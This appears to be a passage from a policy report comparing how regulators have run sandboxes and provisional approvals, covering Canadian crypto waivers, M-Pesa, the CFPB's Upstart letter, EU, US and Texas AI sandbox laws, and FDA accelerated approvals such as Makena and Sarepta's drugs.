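Canada's securities regulators used a sandbox for online platforms where people trade and store crypto-assets. Sarro (2025) found in *Sandbox Fictions* that the regulators were still overseeing these platforms through firm-by-firm waivers long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox. In early 2025, 19 platforms were operating under such waivers, and the terms sometimes differed between platforms without any public explanation. In 2023 and 2024 the regulators also tolerated trading in stablecoins, although they had publicly suggested that the terms didn't allow it.

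Some exceptions outside crypto also lasted for years. The CSA, the umbrella body for Canada's securities regulators, lists an October 2016 decision for AngelList, a platform for investing in start-ups. The regulators were still amending the decision in January 2023.

Allen draws on Sarro's research to explain why the waivers lasted. When their trials ended, the crypto platforms still couldn't comply with the ordinary rules. Insisting on compliance would in practice have closed the businesses, so the regulators made the waivers permanent. Allen argues that once regulators have admitted a firm to a sandbox, its employees and customers leave them "boxed-in".

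The Canadian case is better evidence that pilots weaken later oversight than anything in the British record. Waivers introduced for a trial became the normal way to regulate an industry, and officials let firms go beyond what the waivers seemed to permit. Unlike British firms, which can usually apply for an ordinary licence when they leave the sandbox, the Canadian platforms had no ordinary licence they could realistically get, so when the trial ended, the only options were closure or another exception.

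On the other hand, Sarro credits the regulators with reducing the most serious danger, that a platform's managers would steal or lose customers' assets. This had happened to customers of the Canadian exchange QuadrigaCX in 2019. The regulators could already waive rules for individual firms before the sandbox existed, so they could have made the same exceptions without it. Crypto trading also grew quickly in countries that ran no trial. The sandbox may have made officials more accommodating, but demand from investors would have put pressure on them anyway.

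Sarro suggests setting a deadline for regulators to replace individual waivers with general rules. Such a deadline would have forced the regulators to explain publicly why the exceptions should continue and to apply them equally, though it would not have made the platforms easier to close.

### Kenya: M-Pesa outgrows its permission

M-Pesa, a service for sending money by mobile phone, became far larger than any sandbox test. The Kenyan telephone company Safaricom first tried it in 2005 with a few hundred people. Kenya had no law for payment services run by companies other than banks. In early 2007 the Central Bank of Kenya wrote to Safaricom that it did not object to a launch if, among other conditions, customers' money was kept in trust at a commercial bank. The service opened nationwide that March.

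By late 2008 M-Pesa had millions of customers, and banks were complaining that a telephone company was doing their work without a licence. The finance ministry ordered a review, and in January 2009 the authorities declared the service sound. Parliament passed the National Payment System Act in 2011, when M-Pesa had more than ten million customers. Detailed regulations followed in 2014, seven years after the launch.

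The M-Pesa review came closest to testing whether the authorities were willing to act, but its result is hard to interpret. Closing the service would have cut off millions of people, many of whom used it to send money to their families, and officials must have known this. They also had a good reason to approve it, since the trust arrangement kept customers' money separate from Safaricom's. The banks that wanted tighter rules had their own interests at stake too.

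Kenya's legal powers grew stronger afterwards. The 2011 Act gave the central bank statutory authority over payment companies, where it had previously relied on a letter and Safaricom's co-operation. In 2014 the competition authority ordered Safaricom to let its M-Pesa agents also work for rival services, so the company's size had not put it beyond regulation.

The service did become harder to stop in practice, and by 2014 a shutdown would have disrupted the whole economy. The 2005 trial can't have caused this, because its few hundred users could have gone back to cash. The dependence came from going straight to a national launch under an open-ended permission, with no stage in between at which the central bank had to decide again. Waiting for the Act would have kept the option of stopping the service, but left Kenyans without it for more than four years.

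### The United States: the no-action letter to Upstart

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ended its special treatment of new financial products after about five years. That treatment included no-action letters, which state that the agency doesn't intend to take enforcement action against a company that keeps to certain terms.

The CFPB sent its first no-action letter in September 2017 to Upstart, an online lender. Upstart's software judged borrowers partly on their education and employment, a practice that might break the law against discrimination in lending. In return for the letter, Upstart agreed to report on its lending. In 2019 the CFPB published some results from Upstart's own comparison, in which its model approved 27% more applicants than a conventional model would have, at average interest rates 16% lower. Without the letter, the public would probably not have seen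 these figures.

The CFPB issued Upstart a new three-year letter in November 2020 and withdrew it in June 2022 at the company's request. Upstart wanted to add variables to its model and gave up the letter rather than wait for the agency to review the change. The agency's promise thus depended on knowing what the software did, and Doctronic's contract in Utah has no similar condition.

By then the CFPB had turned against the whole policy. In May 2022 it announced that its no-action letters and sandbox had proved ineffective. It added that some participating firms had publicly claimed benefits that the agency had expressly not given them. This is direct evidence for the legitimacy critique from a regulator that had run such a programme. The no-action letter policy and the main sandbox both lapsed that September. Nabil, who favours sandboxes, attributes this to a lack of interest at the CFPB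 under the Biden administration.

The two explanations could both be true. A new director had taken over in 2021, so the people who ended the policy had not promoted it. Officials who had spent years supporting the participating firms might have judged the results more favorably.

Ending the letters was also easy. Upstart kept lending without one, and the anti-discrimination law had applied to it throughout. Canada's regulators, by contrast, would have had to close businesses and leave their customers to trade elsewhere. The American case shows that a regulator can withdraw a promise when little depends on it, but that is a much weaker test of resolve than having to close businesses.

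### The missing data on enforcement

None of the studies in Allen's review measures whether regulators later enforce the rules less strictly against firms that have been through a sandbox, or whether enforcement weakens across a country after it opens one. Sarro's research comes closest, but it covers one industry in one country and has no comparison group.

Researchers could fill part of the gap with the method Cornelli and colleagues used for funding. They could compare fines, warnings and licence withdrawals between firms that entered early and firms that entered later. More than 50 countries have opened sandboxes in different years, which would allow a similar comparison between countries if researchers could separate the effects of the sandbox from those of other policy changes made at the same time.

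Counting penalties alone would not show whether sandboxes weaken later oversight. Former sandbox firms might receive fewer fines because they had learned to comply, or because officials were reluctant to punish firms they had helped to launch. To distinguish the two, researchers would need a measure of misconduct that didn't come from the regulator, such as complaints upheld by an independent ombudsman. They could then compare how often sandbox firms and other firms were penalized for breaches of similar seriousness.

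## AI sandbox laws: who can stop a trial and when it ends

Canada's crypto waivers outlasted their trials partly because no deadline forced regulators to replace them with general rules. Legislators writing AI sandbox laws can address that problem in advance by specifying which rules a regulator may waive, who may suspend a trial, what the company must report, when permission lapses and what evidence an extension requires. The European Union's AI Act and a Texas statute passed in 2025 cover most of these points. The SANDBOX Act, a bill in the US Congress, would set up a federal programme on very different terms.

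| | EU sandboxes | SANDBOX Act (bill) | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company is excused | Fines under the AI Act, if it follows the agreed plan in good faith | Any federal agency rule that the programme waives | State licences and other waived rules, but not the state's bans on harmful AI uses |
| Who may stop a trial | The national authority, over serious risks that nobody can reduce | The White House science office, for breach of the agreement | The state's technology department |
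| Reports | Exit report on each project; public annual report | Harm within 72 hours; periodic reports to the science office | Quarterly reports to the department |
| When permission lapses | After a period suited to the project | After two years, or ten with renewals | After 36 months |
| What an extension requires | The authority's agreement | No new evidence in most cases | "Good cause" |

### Europe lifts the fines and keeps the rules

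Before selling a "high-risk" AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, a company must show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements on accuracy, human oversight and other matters. A sandbox comes before that step. The company agrees a plan with a national authority, which then supervises development and testing.

Under the current text of the AI Act (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*), authorities cannot fine a participant for breaching the Act if it keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith. The protection extends to other laws if the authorities responsible for them helped supervise the system and gave guidance. The participant must still compensate anyone it harms. Ahern (2025), a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, argues in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that the drafting is less clear than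 it should be, but is better read as lifting only the fines, so the Act's requirements still apply during the trial.

The European Commission's *Article 59*, which covers personal data, comes closest to a true waiver. It lets a company reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only to build systems that serve a substantial public interest in fields such as health or transport. The company must show that anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough, keep the personal data isolated and delete them afterwards. The processing must not lead to any decision about the people concerned.

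National authorities keep all their ordinary supervisory powers and may also suspend a test, temporarily or permanently, if nobody can effectively reduce a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. But the same paragraph of Article 57 requires them to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation in AI in the Union". An official who is unsure whether to halt a trial therefore has a legal instruction that favours letting it run. Utah has a stronger version of this conflict, because one office there both promotes AI and supervises it.

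The reporting rules are stronger on incidents than on individual projects. Each authority must write an annual report covering incidents and lessons learnt, and publish the report or extracts from it. It also writes an exit report on each project. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, may read an exit report only if the company agrees, and it can be published only if both the company and the authority agree. A company whose trial went badly can therefore keep the fullest account of it from regulators in other countries, who would probably learn more from a failure than from a success.

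### A time limit that the regulator can lift

Companies may also test high-risk systems on real users outside a sandbox, under the conditions listed in activeMind.legal's *Article 60*. A test may last six months. The company may extend it once, for another six months, by notifying the authority and explaining why it needs the time, but it does not have to show that the first six months went well. The people involved must give informed consent, with an exception for some police work, and inspectors may arrive unannounced.

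Another condition, which matters particularly for AI agents, is that it must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's "predictions, recommendations or decisions". A bank can throw away a bad credit score, but a company can't recall an email its agent has sent to a customer, and may not be able to restore a file the agent has deleted. To meet this condition, the company would have to build in backups, delays or approval before irreversible steps. The condition protects the practical ability to stop a trial, which the other laws in the table leave to individual agreements.

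Tests on real users inside a sandbox must meet most of the same conditions, but *Article 76* lets the authority set aside the time limit and the specific duty to protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. The authority must still agree on safeguards for health, safety and fundamental rights, so it could hardly leave such people unprotected. Even so, the most closely supervised trials have the weakest limit on their length. The European Commission's *Article 58* requires only that participation last for a period appropriate to the project's complexity and scale, and lets the authority extend it. The article sets no maximum and does not specify any result that the company must achieve first.

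A reasonable argument for this flexibility is that a fixed limit could end a medical trial before slow harms appeared. The AI Act also handles what follows a trial better than Canada's regulators did. A company that has been through a sandbox must still meet the ordinary requirements before it can sell a high-risk system. A good exit report should speed up the assessment against those requirements, but it does not certify that the system meets them.

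In July 2026, the European Union amended these rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which let companies test more kinds of AI outside sandboxes, including AI in medical devices. It also let member states permit road tests and similar trials of AI in products such as vehicles. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 60a AI Act Testing of high-risk AI systems*, national schemes for these products must keep the limit of six months plus a further six, but they don't have to require reversibility, which is understandable because actions such as braking can't be undone.

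This is scope growth in the law itself, and lawmakers can't have based it on much experience with AI sandboxes. The original Act required every member state to have one running by 2 August 2026. About a week before that deadline, the Omnibus moved it to 2 August 2027. The Commission opened a consultation on detailed rules for the sandboxes in December 2025, and the rules were still a draft when the EDPS (2026), the EU's data-protection supervisor, commented on them in March.

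### Ten years under the SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act on 10 September 2025. Its text, in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), would put the sandbox programme under the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In May 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2750* listed no action since the bill was referred to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced. Nobody has tested anything under the bill, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

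A company could ask to be excused from any rule made by a federal agency, including rules that a statute required the agency to write. The agency would have 90 days to answer, with one possible extension of 30 days. If it didn't answer, the director would presume that it had no objection. If it refused, it would have to explain why it could not approve even part of the request, and the company could appeal to the director, who could overrule the agency. The director could also propose waivers. As Lawfare points out, if an agency refused one of these proposals, the science office could appeal and decide the appeal itself.

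A waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, for two years each time, giving a maximum of 10 years. The programme would close 12 years after it opened, so only companies admitted in the first two years could get the full 10 years, and a company admitted four years in could get eight.

A ten-year waiver granted at the end of 2016 would be expiring now, and it would predate the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. If a company replaced the model inside its agent every six months, a ten-year waiver would cover 20 models, but the director would decide on renewal only four times. At each renewal, the director could probably examine at most one of the next four models, because the company would not have built the others yet.

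The bill gives the director one way to respond to such changes, which is to demand a new or amended application at renewal if "relevant information or circumstances have materially changed". A new model might well count. But the bill doesn't require the company to report a new model when it installs one. Upstart, by contrast, had to give up its American no-action letter because it wanted to change its lending model without waiting for a review.

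Under this bill, the director would have to grant the renewal unless they found that something material had changed or that the company had broken its agreement. The company would not need to show that the product had worked or that the waiver was still necessary. The end date would therefore limit the trial much less than it does in Utah, where continuing requires a new decision.

The director could end a waiver early only if the company broke its agreement, and would first have to give the company 30 days to fix the breach. On this wording, if an agent injured people while its maker complied with every term, the director could not revoke the waiver. The agency whose rule had been waived could not punish the company for breaking that rule either. A careful agency could prevent this by insisting on a clause that halts the trial after a serious injury, as Utah did with Nolla's acne prescriptions.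 But if a company won its waiver on appeal, it would be negotiating with an agency that the director had just overruled.

Companies would report more often at the start of a waiver than later. A company would have to notify both the director and the agency within 72 hours of an incident that harmed a consumer. It would also send the director three scheduled reports, the first 40 days into the waiver, the second shortly after the halfway point and the third 30 days before the end. The text seems to require only the last of these in each renewal period. If so, a company with a ten-year waiver would file three scheduled reports in the first two years and four in the remaining eight, when the product would probably have many more users.

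### From waiver to repeal

Besides allowing temporary waivers, the bill would have the director send Congress a yearly list of rules to repeal or amend because companies had been "able to operate safely" without them. Members could then propose a resolution to carry out the recommendations. A committee that had not acted on the resolution within ten legislative days would lose control of it. The House would then debate it for no more than two hours, without amendments, and the Senate could not debate whether to take it up.

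Supporters can fairly say that this is how Congress should learn from a trial. If a rule prevents useful services and protects nobody, Congress ought to remove it for everyone. The fast procedure would stop a temporary exception from lingering for years, as the Canadian ones did, and Congress would still have to vote. Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee argues in *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* that regular reports on how often agencies waive their rules would inform later policy.

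But the number of waivers measures demand for exemptions, and companies want exemptions from good rules as well as bad ones. The bill doesn't say how many cases, or how long a trial, would show that companies can operate safely without a rule. If 3,000 people used a product and none came to harm, the harm rate could still be as high as one in a thousand, by the statistical 3/n rule. A regulation meant to prevent rare disasters would look unnecessary in nearly every trial of that size.

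The procedure is also weighted towards repeal. The director would have to explain why each waived rule "should be amended or repealed", and the wording extends this to rules that agencies had refused to waive. An amendment could make a rule stricter, but the bill's stated purposes are AI development, economic opportunity, jobs and innovation, so recommending tighter rules would fall outside what the programme was set up to do.

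Of the laws compared here, this bill would do the most to weaken oversight after a pilot. A trial without visible harm could lead directly to the loss of a legal power, whereas most of the mechanisms described earlier depend on people gradually changing their habits or losing their nerve. The National Consumer Law Center joined a letter that opposed the bill and objected to waivers lasting up to a decade. The chip designer Arm backed the bill, saying in the Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS* that a transparent waiver process would make AI regulation clearer and more predictable.

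### Texas, Britain and Singapore

Under its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in effect since January 2026, Texas can waive rules without giving up so much control. To take part, a company needs approval from the state's Department of Information Resources and from each agency whose rules are involved. The state's AI council or one of those agencies may recommend removing a participant whose system poses "undue risk to public safety or welfare", even if the company has broken no rule. Participants must still follow the law's own prohibitions, including its ban on designing AI to encourage self-harm.

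The weak point of the Texas law is that the department may extend a trial for "good cause", which the statute does not define. A trial may run for 36 months, three times Utah's first term, before it needs an extension. No trial can reach that limit before 2029, so it will be some time before anyone knows what the department accepts as good cause.

In October 2025 the British government asked for views on a similar scheme, an "AI Growth Lab", in which regulators would relax selected rules for supervised trials in fields such as health care and housebuilding. It suggested that some protections, including consumer and workers' rights, should not be relaxed. The financial regulator had separately started AI Live Testing, in which it advises firms putting AI into use under the existing rules.

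Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened in July 2025, grew out of the pilot that found the leak in Mandarin and pairs companies with testers in the same way. It covers agents and the hidden-instruction attacks that worried Rehberger. Participants get no waiver, so there is no exemption that could outlast the trial or that a regulator might be reluctant to end. The drawback is that a company can leave after a bad result. The sandbox is good for learning how agents fail, but it can't show whether a particular rule is needed, because every participant remains subject to the rules.

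### Staff shortages and the easiest regulator

All these laws depend on officials who can judge unfamiliar technology, and Ahern doubts that Europe has enough of them. An authority that runs an AI sandbox needs people who understand the software, the AI Act, product safety and fundamental rights, and who can work with data protection, competition and consumer regulators. The AI Act requires "sufficient resources" but doesn't define "sufficient". The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) cites a World Bank warning, based on financial sandboxes, that extra administrative work and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits.

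Understaffing is more dangerous where a regulator's failure to respond counts as approval. Under the SANDBOX Act, an agency too busy to review an application within 90 days would lose its chance to object. European tests outside a sandbox count as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, except in countries whose law doesn't allow tacit approval. Under either rule, an understaffed regulator would permit more trials than a fully staffed one and have fewer people to watch them.

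Ahern's other main worry is that companies will pick the most lenient sandbox. National authorities can't waive the AI Act, but they can differ in how they interpret it, how much testing they ask for and how quickly they let a company finish. They also have a reason to compete, because governments hope a popular sandbox will attract AI businesses. The Act gives companies more reason to seek out a lenient authority, because participation in one country's sandbox must have the same legal effects throughout the Union. A generous exit report from one authority could therefore help a company in every member state.

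This prediction is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it happening. When Ahern surveyed the member states in June 2025, only Spain had an AI sandbox running, so companies had little choice of sandbox. The bodies that certify high-risk systems are also independent of the sandboxes and don't have to accept an exit report's conclusions. Ahern gives equal weight to the opposite risk, that companies will stay away. A sandbox doesn't exempt them from most laws or give them a certificate at the end, and it lets regulators see their weaknesses. If few companies apply, authorities may feel more pressure to be lenient with those that do.

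Spain's sandbox offers early evidence on whether sandboxes train regulators or only help the companies they admit. It accepted 12 of 44 applications, including those for a credit-scoring tool, a system that checks job applications and an automated telephone service that monitors patients. Officials chose a mixture so that they would learn about several industries. They also planned to publish technical guides based on the work to help companies that had not been accepted. Such guides are a sensible answer to the complaint that sandboxes benefit only their participants, though the other 32 applicants still went without individual advice and protection from fines.

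If the director proposed a waiver under the SANDBOX Act and it was approved, any company could apply to use it. That would be fairer to competitors, but it would turn an experiment with one company into an exemption for a whole industry, which a regulator can't watch as closely as 12 projects.

Ahern's survey offers weak evidence that running one sandbox prepares a country to run another. Of the ten member states that had an AI sandbox or had announced clear plans for one, eight had already run a financial sandbox. Of the 16 without detailed public plans, eight had run one, or ten according to another list in the same article. The difference is too small to prove much with so few countries, and governments that like sandboxes may open more of them. Regulators can also practise in simulations, without exposing the public to anything. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, published by Germany's federal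 network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists a simulated sandbox among the agency's pilot projects.

European governments are becoming more willing to suspend rules. On 4 December 2026, member states agreed on common principles for sandboxes in all fields, under which participants may receive temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). Governments should also keep the administrative burden low under these principles. The principles are a recommendation and do not change the AI Act, but Divissenko's *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) describes the Commission's September proposal for them as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Most member states will be opening their first AI sandbox in the same period, with an August 2027 deadline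 and very few finished trials to learn from.

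## Drugs and medical software allowed on provisional evidence

Few AI sandboxes have run long enough to show what happens after a trial. American drug regulation has a much longer record. Since 1992 the FDA has used a procedure called accelerated approval to let companies sell hundreds of drugs before proving that they work, and researchers have counted how many of those drugs were later shown to work.

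### Selling first and confirming later

A full trial of a cancer drug can take years, because researchers have to wait to see how long patients live. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can instead approve a drug based on an indirect measure, such as how far tumours shrink, if it judges that measure "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer or feel better. If they do, the FDA converts the approval to an ordinary one; if they don't, it may withdraw it.

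The FDA created accelerated approval during the HIV epidemic, after patient groups demanded earlier access to new treatments. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each.

Accelerated approval is looser than a sandbox because the company may sell the drug to any number of patients across the country, and the approval lasts until someone withdraws it. But the company has to answer a specific question, usually by comparing patients who get the drug with similar patients who don't. Such a comparison is much better evidence than a count of cases in which nothing went wrong.

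### Makena's twelve years on the market

Makena was an injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth prematurely. The evidence for it came from one trial of 463 women, completed in 2002. According to FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022), 37% of the women who received the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those who received a placebo. The researchers had planned the trial expecting a rate of 37% in the placebo group, the same rate that the women on Makena had.

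The trial also hadn't shown that the babies were healthier. In 2006 the FDA's outside advisers voted 16 to 5 that birth before 37 weeks was not an adequate stand-in for babies' health. The FDA accepted that measure in February 2011, on the company's third submission, because new research had found that babies born only a few weeks early also face higher risks. The agency relaxed its position openly and for a scientific reason, so this was not normalization of deviance.

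Makena's confirmatory trial, with 1,708 women, found no benefit. Among babies whose mothers had received the drug, 5.4% died or had a serious complication, compared with 5.2% in the placebo group. The drug didn't reduce premature births either. Yet it stayed on the market for a total of twelve years and two months.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the confirmatory trial after approval | February 2011 to October 2018 | 7 years 8 months |
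| Announcing the result | to March 2019 | 5 months |
| Proposing withdrawal | to October 2020 | 19 months |
| Granting the company a hearing | to August 2021 | 10 months |
| Preparing and holding the hearing | to October 2022 | 14 months |
| Reaching a decision | to April 2023 | 6 months |

Makena's early approval slowed the trial and made its result easier to dispute. Once American women could get the drug from their doctors, few wanted to join a study in which they might receive a placebo, so the company recruited mostly in Russia and Ukraine. Makena's last owner, Covis, later argued that the result didn't apply to American women because about three-quarters of the participants lived elsewhere.

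The company also had little financial reason to hurry. Brennan (2019) reports in *Makena Withdrawal* that AMAG, which bought the drug in 2014, sold more than $1 billion of it while the trial was still running.

In October 2019 the FDA's advisers agreed unanimously that the failed trial had not confirmed a benefit for babies, but they split 9 to 7 in favour of withdrawing the drug. AMAG noted that five of the six advisers who practised obstetrics wanted to keep it available while the company gathered more data. The FDA's drug centre did not propose withdrawal until nearly a year after the vote.

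The company then used its right to a hearing, which took three days. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023) describes extra time for the company to submit evidence, the acting commissioner's withdrawal from the case because of her earlier involvement, and a year of preparation that included disputes over documents.

Covis argued that doctors treated Makena as standard care and that removing it would leave at-risk women with no approved treatment. The FDA's staff replied that the drug had probably become standard care because it was the only approved treatment. The approval had created the reliance that Covis now cited as a reason to keep it. Covis also offered to run another trial while continuing to sell the drug. The staff expected that to take at least ten more years, and thought that recruitment in the United States would be possible only if Makena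 came off the market first.

Meanwhile, women were receiving up to 20 injections during a pregnancy for no demonstrated benefit, with risks that included blood clots and depression. When the FDA finally withdrew Makena and its generic versions, the decision took effect the same day. According to Fortune (2023), this was the first time the agency had formally forced out a drug it had approved on promising early data.

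The Makena case is strong evidence that early permission can leave a regulator with worse information and make a product harder to remove. It is weaker evidence that early permission reduces the regulator's will to remove it. The FDA's staff took 19 months to act on the failed trial, but they then spent two and a half years fighting to withdraw a drug that many obstetricians still wanted.

### Faster withdrawals

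Only three companies have ever contested a proposal to withdraw an accelerated approval. Their drugs were Makena, Avastin (for breast cancer) and Pepaxto (for a blood cancer). Avastin's approval was withdrawn 11 months after the proposal, Pepaxto's after seven months and Makena's after 30.

Kaltenboeck and colleagues attribute Pepaxto's quicker removal to powers that Congress gave the FDA in December 2022. But the agency removed Avastin's breast-cancer approval in 2011 under the old law, so that law can't explain all of the delay in removing Makena. Makena's owner also had more grounds to contest removal, because Makena had one favourable trial and one unfavourable one, whereas four trials had failed to confirm Avastin's benefit.

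Most companies accept withdrawal without a hearing once the FDA makes its view clear. Some withdrawals affect only one use of a drug. On 30 September 2026 the FDA withdrew its accelerated approval of Zepzelca for patients whose small cell lung cancer had grown despite chemotherapy, after a trial failed to show longer survival. Doctors can still prescribe it with another drug as maintenance treatment (Attobrah 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). California's freeway ban on Waymo was similarly limited.

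### Late trials and confirmed benefits

*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general, covers all 278 accelerated approvals granted by the FDA's drug centre up to the end of 2021. Of these, 104 still had unfinished confirmatory trials. Thirty-five of the 104 had missed an original completion date, four of them by between five and nearly twelve years. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid had spent more than $18 billion in four years on the drugs with late trials.

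The remaining 69 were not late. By the FDA's count in June 2022, 73 of the 108 products awaiting confirmation had been on the market for less than three years. Delays have continued since then, and not only for drugs with accelerated approval. Using FDA records, Hilzenrath (2026) found in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that many of the studies companies carry out after approval were behind schedule or overdue.

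Most of these drugs are eventually shown to have a benefit. *Trends and postmarketing outcomes of accelerated approvals*, which covers 1992 to 2025, reports that 60% had a verified benefit, 26% were still in trials and 14% had been withdrawn. Excluding those still in trials, about four in five succeeded. The figures for cancer drugs are similar. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* followed 167 approved uses and found that by August 2024 the FDA had converted 102 to full approval and 31 had been withdrawn.

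But full approval doesn't always mean that patients live longer or better. Axios' *Fast-tracked cancer drugs often fail to prove benefit* (2024) describes a study that included 46 cancer approvals with more than five years of follow-up. Becker's Hospital Review's *Only 43% of fast-tracked cancer drugs show benefits* reports that the FDA had converted about 63% of them to full approval, but only 43% had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life. Those percentages correspond to 29 and 20 approvals, so at least nine were converted without showing either benefit.

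Some of those nine may still help patients. In some trials, people in the comparison group can switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which shrinks any difference in survival. The FDA may also accept a second indirect measure, such as the time before a cancer grows, as confirmation. That confirmation is weaker than originally expected, so a regulator that counts only conversions to regular approval will overestimate how often its early decisions were right.

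Doctors, too, seem to pay little attention to whether a drug's benefit is confirmed. Precision Medicine Online's *With New Authorities, FDA Continuing to Balance Access, Uncertainty* describes a study in which prescribing for 29 cancer uses rose by an average of 23 percentage points after accelerated approval and by about one point after full approval. Investors likewise responded more to a firm's admission to Britain's regulatory sandbox than to its results. Regulators may therefore need to attach a more prominent warning to provisional permission than they usually do.

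### What Congress changed in December 2022

The late trials, together with the FDA's disputed approval of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021, led Congress to give the agency more power. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must report progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and the agency can withdraw approval through a quicker procedure. Under its later guidance, a trial is "under way" when it has a realistic completion date, is making progress towards it and has begun to enrol patients.

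The FDA has used the first power. In March 2024 it rejected two applications from the drug company Regeneron for lack of progress on confirmatory trials, according to Fierce Pharma's *'Most' cancer meds approved under FDA's accelerated pathway couldn't prove survival benefit*. But in September 2025 it approved Forzinity, a drug for a genetic disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States, and let the company wait until early 2026 to start enrolling patients in its confirmatory trial.

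Cancer drugs took an average of three years to reach full approval if the confirmatory trial was running when the FDA first approved them and 4.9 years if it began later, according to FDA figures in Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway*. The early start may not explain the whole gap, since a company with plenty of money and a promising drug is more likely to begin early. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that companies finished trials sooner for drugs that turned out to have larger benefits.

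Makena shows the limits of this requirement. Its confirmatory trial began 15 months before approval and still took nearly nine years. If the new withdrawal procedure had cut the final stage from 30 months to seven, the length of Pepaxto's, Makena would still have been on sale for more than ten years.

Trials appear to be finishing sooner. In *Trends and postmarketing outcomes of accelerated approvals*, the average time to full approval fell from 57 months in 1992–2014 to about 38 months in 2015–2025. This probably overstates the improvement, because a recent drug enters the average only if its trial has already finished. A drug approved in 2023 whose trial will run until 2030, for example, isn't counted yet. Companies with drugs approved between 2021 and 2025 expect to finish their trials in 46.5 months on average, which is longer than the 38-month average and may still prove optimistic.

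The FDA also became more willing to withdraw approvals, but that change began before the new law, so its willingness evidently depends on more than its legal powers. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that it withdrew six cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021 and has withdrawn 25 since. Across all drugs, 18 of the 35 withdrawals in the inspector general's review had come since January 2021 (RAPS, *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval pathway*).

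In 2016, the FDA granted accelerated approval to Exondys 51, Sarepta's drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne. The drug was supposed to restore a missing protein. Senior FDA staff thought patients would need at least 10% of the normal level for a benefit to be likely, but those in the trials had less than 1%. Sarepta missed its deadline for confirmatory results, but the FDA let it keep selling the drug and went on to approve similar Sarepta drugs on comparably weak evidence.

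Sarepta's gene therapy Elevidys failed to meet the main goal of its confirmatory trial. Patients who received it improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement, against 1.9 points for those on placebo, a difference that chance could explain. The FDA nevertheless gave the therapy full approval for patients who could walk and extended accelerated approval to those who couldn't. After several patients died of liver failure, the agency demanded that Sarepta halt shipments. After families protested, it let treatment resume for patients who could walk.

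These decisions fit the erosion claim better than anything in Makena's history. The FDA accepted weak evidence twice and widened an approval after a failed trial. But it did so amid open disagreement and under pressure from parents whose children had a fatal disease and few other options. That looks more like a political choice to accept the risk than a gradual failure to notice it.

Sarepta's drugs may also be unrepresentative. The inspector general later reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and had concerns about three, all of which the FDA had granted despite objections from its own reviewers or advisers (HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*). Ordinary approval doesn't always mean a longer wait for proof, either. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes cancer drugs that received ordinary approval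 on indirect measures, without the confirmatory trials that accelerated approval requires. Compared with that, provisional approval leaves the regulator with more control.

### Pre-Cert: approving the developer

Unlike drugs, medical software can change every week after approval, so a regulator that reviews each version will struggle to keep up. In July 2017 the FDA began a pilot called Pre-Cert to test a different approach. The agency would examine a developer's methods and safety culture, then give that developer's products a lighter review.

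Nine companies took part in the FDA's precertification pilot for medical software. The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) explains that a federal law on paperwork requires special clearance before an agency collects the same information from ten or more companies. The FDA visited companies, examined how they tested and updated their software, and collected about 250 performance measures, such as complaints and the number of faulty releases the companies had to reverse.

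The FDA then tried the lighter review on mock applications. Every real product still went through the ordinary process, and the mock results did not affect the decision. The FDA could therefore compare the two methods without exposing patients to devices that only the lighter review had approved. No company came to depend on the new method, so nobody lost anything when the FDA ended it in September 2022.

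The FDA's legal powers limited the pilot. The agency couldn't make participants supply more information than the law already required. It also planned to use a procedure for new types of device, under which any special conditions it set for a participant's product would have applied to similar products from other companies, so it could not confine the experiment to the nine developers it had examined. Few of those developers' products were suitable for testing. The FDA concluded that the scheme was impractical without new legislation.

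A lawyer could have found some of these obstacles in 2017, but the FDA took five years to confirm them. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* mentions an expert who had warned the agency early on that it lacked the authority.

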